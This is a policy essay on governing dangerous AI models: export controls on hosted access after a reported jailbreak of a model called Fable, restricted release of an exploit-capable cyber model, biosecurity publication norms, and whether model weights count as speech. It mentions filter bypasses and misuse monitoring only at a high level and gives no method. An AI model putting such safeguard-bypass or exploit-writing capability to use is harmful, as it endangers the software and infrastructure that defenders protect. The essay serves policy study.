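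The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or a reviewer Anthropic chose, and the government may have had classified evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

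The accounts of the refusal are easier to reconcile. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the June 12 demand, officials had given no warning that they saw Fable as a national security threat. Uren (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that an official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release and the company had declined. Anthropic may have spent its 90 minutes arguing that the flaw was trivial, which officials could reasonably have taken as a refusal.

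Trust was already poor. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about this jailbreak.

### Why a letter can impose a duty at once

The Commerce Department normally adds a license requirement by writing a rule, which can take months or years. But export rules let its Bureau of Industry and Security send a particular company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach certain users. Because the letter applies a general rule already in force, the duty begins when the company receives it.

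This speed makes sense for goods. If an official learns that a crate of advanced chips is about to leave for a Chinese military laboratory, a public comment period would be useless. The bureau has used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Kessler said that, unlike license applications, the letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The rule that Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. He wrote that officials feared such users could obtain the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave that fear a factual basis, but calls a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented.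 Such a requirement also covers users with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian hospital. Lutnick also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technology.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would justify lifting the order, and who would decide. A statute on dangerous model releases would normally settle such questions in advance.

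Anthropic had little chance of a quick appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency action, so challengers must argue mainly that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One customer, a legal software company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic's practical recourse was to negotiate with the officials who had issued the order, while its best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

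### Is hosted access an export?

Nobody who used Fable received its weights. To justify the order, Commerce had to treat a user's exchange with Anthropic's servers as an export of the model, or as a "release" of it when the user was a foreigner inside the United States.

The bureau's own earlier statements support the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies still rely on, it said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it explained that a person's potential access to technology does not release it, because that person has not learned anything about how it works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users are in the same position because they never see the weights, architecture or source code.

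The possibility of distillation would be a weak reason for Commerce to treat a chat with a model as a release of its weights. Users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from one.

The government's argument is stronger if it concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled weapon, those instructions might themselves count as controlled technology, and Rozenshtein thinks the order might rest on this idea. That would support requiring a license for particular kinds of output. To justify a ban on all foreign access, including for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's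 filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this, and the letter did not name any controlled item that the models would help someone make.

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Its legality is much less clear for ordinary users, who were nearly everyone it affected. China's draft takes the opposite position from the order on these users, explicitly stating that hosted access is not a technology export.

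### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. Members were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centers outside China, and the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing export controls did not apply to this. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," said Bill Huizenga, another Republican, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

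The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It covers any item under US export jurisdiction, so it could apply to a hosted model as well as a chip. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval, and it might not have to tell them about a letter to a single company. The bill would settle much of the argument about Commerce's power, but it would not add a standard of evidence or a right of appeal.

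Critics of the June order see the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, since the House would otherwise have had no reason to grant it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. Lawler said the rules did not apply to remote access, while Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said only that they did not "explicitly" cover it.

The Senate received the bill and referred it to its banking committee, where a similar bill from two Republicans and two Democrats had been pending since December 2025. The House bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Commerce has used its existing powers to deal with part of the chip problem, through the November rule on supplying data centers. The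 bill is therefore less urgent for chips now, but the legal question remains open for hosted models.

### Was the order justified?

A defender of the order can point out that Anthropic had said models of this class were too dangerous for the public, then offered one to the public behind filters. As Uren notes, that plan works only if the filters do. On June 12 officials knew that someone had got past the filters within two days of launch, and they could not rule out a broader jailbreak. Because a hosted model can be switched off and on again, customers would lose a few weeks of access if officials acted and were wrong. If officials waited and the danger was real, criminals might use that time to attack banks and power grids. The United States also has no general law that lets it order a software recall, so export control may have been the only quick tool available.

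This is a good argument for a short emergency stop, but a weaker one for the order Lutnick issued. The order sorted people by nationality, which has nothing to do with the flaw. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have left the jailbreak unfixed and kept Fable available to criminals in America, while a security team in Toronto lost access. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not follow it literally. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak because their version had few safeguards to bypass. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

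Much of the harm fell on defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the order to be withdrawn, arguing that it took good tools from people protecting software while attackers could use comparable models. Allied governments that relied on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems lost it without notice, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Lutnick's June 26 exemption helped only the organizations on his list, whereas the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions protect anyone disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack, including small security firms unknown to officials. A future order on a hosted model could also exempt people based on what they are doing, but the developer would then have to judge which customers were really defenders.

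The order did give the government influence over other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary testing program that President Trump set up ten days before the order. On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, the government got another developer to release its new models to a small group of partners first. But developers cannot know how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government sends them a letter. Only days before the order, Amodei had called for a legal power to block unsafe models, but he wanted it to come with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

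None of this would have worked on an open-weight model, because Commerce could not have recalled the copies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that he did not see how an administration that took this view of Fable could permit an open-weight version of Mythos. Uren expects open-weight models with similar abilities within a year or two. A letter from the US government will not be enough to stop a developer in Beijing from releasing one.

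## How do publication norms for hazardous research work?

Under publication norms, scientists consider whether a result could help someone do serious harm before they publish it, and they withhold some of it if the danger is great enough. Funders and journals can add pressure, but the norms depend mostly on researchers agreeing to them. A developer in Beijing who is not bound by a letter from the US Commerce Department could therefore still choose to follow a norm. Biologists have the most experience with such norms, and AI companies have tried versions of them since 2019.

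### Information hazards and ways to limit them

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The danger can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a general idea, since merely knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible encourages others to build one. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also be hazardous, because it saves an attacker from searching for the best method.

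Weights are mainly a data hazard, even though a file of weights is neither true nor false. The same could be said of a blueprint for a nuclear weapon, which is one of Bostrom's examples of a data hazard. A company can also create an idea hazard by announcing what its model can do, even if it never releases the model.

Bostrom warned that clumsy secrecy often backfires. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. But he catalogued harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so editors can't use his definition of an information hazard to decide what to leave out.

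Someone other than the authors can review a paper before publication. If the reviewers are worried, the authors can redact it, delay it until a vaccine or other defense is ready, or send the full version only to vetted readers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, proposed four tests for when a bird-flu study might need such treatment in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012):

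1. The work produces a virus that could do substantial harm.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing or weak.
4. Someone could misuse the work with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

The board did not require a study to meet all four, and it acknowledged that each involves judgment. It had learned this from a long dispute over two papers.

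### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. To investigate whether it could evolve to do so, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

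The US government, which had funded the work, asked NSABB to review both manuscripts in the fall of 2011. The board had no legal power over the journals. It advised them to publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had recommended open publication of papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus.

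The editors agreed to consider redaction only if there was a way to send the full details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The government started looking for a way to do this. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After a February meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

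In late March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers no longer seemed to offer a quick route to misuse, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data suggested that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Members also feared that American secrecy would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance needs.

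Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. Officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work", he said, because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency wanted to run one.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper still contained directly usable instructions and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit from the paper soon. One opponent of full publication, Michael Osterholm, still argued that the details should have gone only to people who needed them. Anthony Fauci, who headed the US infectious-disease institute, replied that open publication attracts useful ideas from scientists in unexpected fields.

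*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. According to CIDRAP's *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012), Erasmus officials said that Fouchier had explained his aims and the virus's properties more clearly but had not changed the methods or results. The review therefore delayed the paper without removing the content that had worried the board. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference the previous September, so the idea was already public and redaction could have protected only the data.

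### US policy since the dispute

The board had long argued that a finished manuscript is a bad place to start oversight, because by then the experiment has been done and several people know how to repeat it. The US government has since concentrated on funding decisions, which come before the research.

Epstein (2025) traces the history of US policy on pathogen research in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A March 2012 policy required extra review of federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and were likely to produce one of seven worrying effects. In 2013 the health department added conditions for H5N1 work, including that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because a laboratory that makes a virus that would never arise naturally is the only source of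 the danger it studies. The White House paused funding for certain flu, SARS and MERS experiments in 2014 after accidents at government laboratories, and the health department resumed such funding in 2017 under a new review process.

Only four projects went through that process in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might fall under it. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but the gap suggests that a system that relies on researchers to identify their own hazardous projects can miss many of them. The same problem would arise if AI developers, who have more money at stake, decided for themselves whether their models needed review.

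The government merged its policies in 2024, but President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before the merged policy had much chance to work. His order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which roughly means experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

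The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It drops the list of pathogens and bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes and its results could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Projects that might lead to such an outcome need a recommendation from a new independent review body. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system.

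Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

The policy is much more lenient about publication. Editors who receive a potentially dangerous manuscript "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The policy is even more lenient about software. The funding ban covers plans to build a computer-designed pathogen, but generally not purely computational research. A university could therefore use federal money to train a virus-designing model without breaching the ban, although a White House group is supposed to monitor such work.

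Epstein points out that no president can extend these rules to private laboratories without authority from Congress. But under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research and report any dangerous gain-of-function work that others fund.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news articles. It withheld the weights of the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, comments and product reviews. OpenAI called this staged release and described it as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

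*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that defenders could study it. For a few months the team sent the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, then published them for everyone.

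GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so it is hard to tell from this case whether delaying release prevents harm. The case does show that one company's restraint achieves little when two students can copy its work within the year.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had relied too readily on the comparison with software flaws. They proposed asking whether a given publication would help attackers or defenders more.

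A publication helps an attacker only if they can use the information and could not have found it elsewhere. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who benefits also depends on which parts of an AI system are released. A skilled team can rebuild the code from a good paper, whereas weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

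Publication also helps defenders more when an effective defense exists and is easy to spread. A programmer can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was for the building to give up its master-key system. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

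Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people's habit of recognizing each other by voice can't be patched. Software that detects AI output helps, but attackers can discard whatever the detector catches and use the rest. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which could discover the same techniques without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in software security. They did not consider the other benefits of open research, which might still outweigh the harm.

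They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This is a good answer to marginal-risk arguments such as Moonshot's defense of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Their argument needs some adjustment for today's models. In 2020 the main worry was fake text and voices, but much of the worry now is about hacking, which targets software that someone can patch. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, and they would benefit most from having it before attackers do. However, people can keep using published weights to find new flaws, whereas publishing a single flaw leaves defenders with only one problem to fix.

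### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and restricted it to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other groups that maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

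The partners were supposed to use the model for defense. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security and promised to share what it learned, according to Particle News' *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing restricts access to Claude Mythos cyber model*. *Project Glasswing*, an independent summary of the model's documentation, notes that automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block partners' requests. A filter that stopped every exploit would have made the model useless for testing whether a flaw was real.

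In 2012, the biosecurity board could find no way to give some people the details without the risk that they would pass them on. Hosted access solved this problem for Mythos. Anthropic could let a bank's security team use the model without giving them a copy, and could close the team's account later.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Publishing the card without selling the model closely resembles the board's original advice on the flu papers, to publish the finding and withhold the means of reproducing it. Outsiders could use the card to scrutinize the decision, but rival developers and intelligence services could also learn from it what was now possible, and those with enough chips and engineers could start working toward it.

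By launch, Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer users became.

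The head start was also short. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted organizations. It kept this arrangement after the June export order. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the same division for the 5.1 versions, except that the vetted group now includes researchers as well as defenders.

Anthropic alone decided who was a defender. It made sense to start with the companies that maintain the most widely used software, since one patch to a browser protects all its users. But a hospital running old, specialized software might have needed the model just as much, and it had no right to apply or appeal. The 2026 research policy at least requires the members of its review body to have no conflicts of interest, whereas Anthropic was choosing among its own customers, suppliers and competitors.

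### Does a weights file resemble a dangerous paper?

Someone who wants to misuse a paper has to understand it and carry out the work it describes. Repeating Fouchier's experiments, for example, would require a secure animal laboratory, trained staff and a lot of time. Someone with a weights file needs a suitable computer and can then ask the model to perform a task. The model also supplies some of the expertise the user lacks. Weights therefore meet the biosecurity board's fourth test, that misuse requires little further information or skill, much more easily than most papers do.

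How closely a model resembles a published paper depends on the harm. Anthropic reported that Mythos could find a flaw and write a working attack with little human input, so a model can do much of a hacker's work. In biology, the user still has to grow the pathogen, so the model is more like a paper.

The tools of restraint also work differently on weights.

| Tool | Dangerous paper | Model weights |
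|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | A university, funder or journal can insist on it | The developer decides, unless a law or contract involves someone else |
| Redaction | The authors delete the methods | The developer filters the training data, which has worked better for biology than for hacking |
| Delay | Gives time to prepare vaccines or surveillance | Gives time to patch software, until another developer releases a similar model |
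| Vetted access | Readers can forward the text | Hosted users never receive a copy, but anyone given the file can forward it |

The last row is the most important for policy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Staged release works well when the developer hosts the model during the early stages. Once the developer shares the weights, even with a small group, it has to trust every recipient and their computer security.

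The other major difference is that a virologist normally has to get a grant, satisfy a safety committee and persuade a journal, while a company can pay for its own training run and upload the weights without anyone else's agreement. American pathogen policy has a gap for privately funded research, and most leading AI models are privately funded.

This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The journals in the bird-flu case were weak gatekeepers, since the board could only advise them and they eventually published everything. AI companies have sometimes restrained themselves without a gatekeeper. OpenAI trained a malicious version of gpt-oss before releasing it, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. But both companies set their own standards and judged their own results.

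Governments pay for university computing and buy AI services, so they could create a gatekeeper by requiring recipients of that money to get an outside review before publishing powerful weights. As in the 2026 research policy, the condition could cover all of an institution's models, including privately funded ones. Universities that depend on grants would probably comply, but a company with billions of dollars in other revenue could turn the money down, and Moonshot doesn't need American grants. A law requiring review of every release would reach more developers, but in the United States it would face free-speech objections.

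Hosting platforms are the nearest equivalent to journals. Hugging Face, the best-known public repository of models, lets publishers require users to request access before downloading, and in 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. A platform could go further and ask for a risk assessment before accepting any highly capable model, much as journals ask for proof of ethical approval. Companies often publish weights to attract attention, so losing the most popular site would shrink their audience. But they could still use their own websites, file-sharing networks or a rival platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

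Voluntary restraint works best when only a few people can do the dangerous work and they all know each other. The 39 flu researchers could halt a line of research because hardly anyone else could continue it. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which is promising, but they compete for customers and investors in countries that distrust each other. A virologist who holds back loses some time and perhaps a discovery, but a company that holds back while its rivals publish loses business without making anyone much safer. Even the virologists decided for themselves when to stop and, in January 2013, when to resume.

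## Does free-speech law limit control over publishing weights?

In the United States, free-speech law probably limits government control over publishing weights but doesn't rule it out. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. If they do, a law that makes developers get permission before publishing them would need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Export licensing currently offers little of this.

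### Why this is mainly an American question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts apply it most strictly to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, over the government's objection that this would harm national security. The government normally has to let people publish and punish them afterward if they broke the law. For model weights, punishment is a poor substitute for preventing publication, because other people will still have copies.

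Governments elsewhere have more room to restrict publication. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that have a basis in law and are necessary for aims such as national security. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's injunctions against newspapers that had reported on *Spycatcher*, but only until the book came out in the United States. After that, there was little secrecy left to protect. China's constitution mentions freedom of speech too, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it.

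The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle if regulators treat weights as information than if they treat them as a product. A safety standard for brakes doesn't censor the carmaker, but a government that restricts weights because they contain dangerous information has accepted much of the developer's argument that it is restricting speech. Calling weights a product doesn't settle the question, because judges look at what a law restricts. A product law that required approval for every upload would raise the same First Amendment question. US export rules have mostly not raised it so far because they exclude published material.

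### A magazine article and encryption code

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen comes up with it. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge ordered the magazine not to print the article. He accepted that it was not a building manual, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. Before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper published a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

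The case shows that a judge may stop a publication if the danger is great enough, but it is a weak precedent because no higher court reviewed it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the usual test as a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, and they think a scheme for classifying AI research papers would have to pass it. Harm from a dangerous model could easily be irreparable, but it would be harder to show that the harm is direct and immediate, because someone still has to download the model and decide to misuse it.

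Encryption cases are a closer comparison for weights, because encryption software also does something when a computer runs it. Three federal appeals courts ruled on computer code around 2000, and the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) discusses all three decisions.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or his paper about it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely and to review each other's work, much as mathematicians use equations. It also faulted the licensing procedure for setting no firm deadline for decisions and giving applicants no access to a court. The court then withdrew the opinion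 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the panel did so. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although Rozenshtein notes that courts and technology companies have relied on it since.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read.

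Junger's victory was only partial. The Sixth Circuit said judges should consider the code's practical function by applying intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which judges usually apply to laws aimed at what people say, is much harder to pass. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed intermediate scrutiny.

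In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, even in machine-readable form that few people read. It still upheld the ban on posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than what it communicated to readers. Of the three decisions, *Corley* is the most useful to a government that wants to restrict weights, because a court could uphold the restriction even if it found that weights are speech.

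### From licensing to notification

The encryption rules changed while these cases were in the courts. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, but exporters still needed licenses. From January 2000 anyone could put publicly available encryption source code online without a license, as long as they emailed Commerce a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. In 2021 Commerce dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods.

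The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change. American companies were also losing sales, and foreign encryption was already easy to get. But the change gives regulators a tested alternative to licensing. They could require a developer to tell the government which weights it is publishing and to attach its test results, which would hardly burden speech.

Notification would also achieve much less than a license, because officials who got an email about Snuffle could not stop anyone from downloading it. Requiring notice a month before the upload could give officials more influence, much as China's draft would let them object beforehand. But a compulsory wait is itself a short prior restraint. A court might accept a month for safety testing if the law ended the wait automatically, but an open-ended wait would amount to a license.

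### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it post the files while the case continued, without deciding whether they were speech. The judges reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would cause the company some delay, whereas files wrongly allowed online would stay there forever. The same reasoning applies almost unchanged to model weights.

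The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. New Jersey's attorney general then threatened to sue the company, and the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026.

The Third Circuit distinguished between whether the First Amendment covers something at all and whether it protects that thing from a particular law. The judges held that the Amendment covers code only if the use that the law restricts involves communicating ideas, which the publisher has to show. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of files without explaining how anyone used them to express anything, and it had turned down a chance to fix its complaint.

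The judges also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. They said that playing a score is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. They found code more like navigational charts, the technical tools that the court in the mushroom-book case had compared to products. A ruling that weights are products in this sense would therefore also weaken the claim that they are speech.

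Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improves technology companies' chances because it confirms that the First Amendment can cover code. That may be right for source code, but the decision is less encouraging for publishers of weights, who would have to prove an expressive use that many have never considered.

In August 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but that doesn't mean it will take the case. If it took the case and agreed with Defense Distributed, publishers of weights would no longer need to prove much about how people use the weights.

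### The argument that weights are speech

The argument has four steps.

1. The First Amendment covers the communication of information and ideas in whatever form people use, including code.
2. Publishing weights communicates information or ideas.
3. A rule against uploading weights restricts that communication, as well as what people later do with the model.
4. The government must therefore justify the rule under the First Amendment, and a license requirement needs an especially good justification.

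The appeals courts broadly accept the first step, though the Third Circuit wants evidence of expressive use. Most of the disagreement is about the second. The 2024 Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights almost never express anything because no human writes them or can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive if the person intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, and a list of a trillion numbers meets neither condition.

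This objection is good but not conclusive. The government could not require a license to publish photographs or songs, even though photographers don't choose each pixel and nobody reads the bytes of a music file. Developers also shape a model's output by selecting its training data and designing its guardrails. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares these decisions to the editorial choices that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange posts. But unlike a music file, which plays something a person composed, a model produces answers that neither its developer nor its user thought of. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion in *Moody* whether the protection would extend to decisions that a company hands over to AI.

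Scholars disagree about those answers too. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its outputs are not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them. Peter Salib agrees that the outputs are not protected speech but thinks models should get the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Judges seem more likely to accept Salib's view, since a law against models that criticize the government would plainly be censorship even if models have no intentions.

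Research is the best reason to treat publishing weights as communication. Other scientists need the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, to check the team's findings. That use is close to the peer review that impressed the *Bernstein* judges. Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Rozenshtein quotes, answered this kind of argument by comparing it to handing somebody a new padlock to explain how it works. That may be the best way to explain it, but it doesn't make the padlock speech, since otherwise almost anything a government regulates would count as speech about itself.

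Under the Third Circuit's approach, a university that publishes weights for other scientists to examine might have a First Amendment claim, while a company that releases similar weights as a coding assistant might not. This distinction would be awkward to apply, because the company could attach a research paper to its release. A judge would probably consider why most people download the model.

### Rozenshtein's case and the main reply

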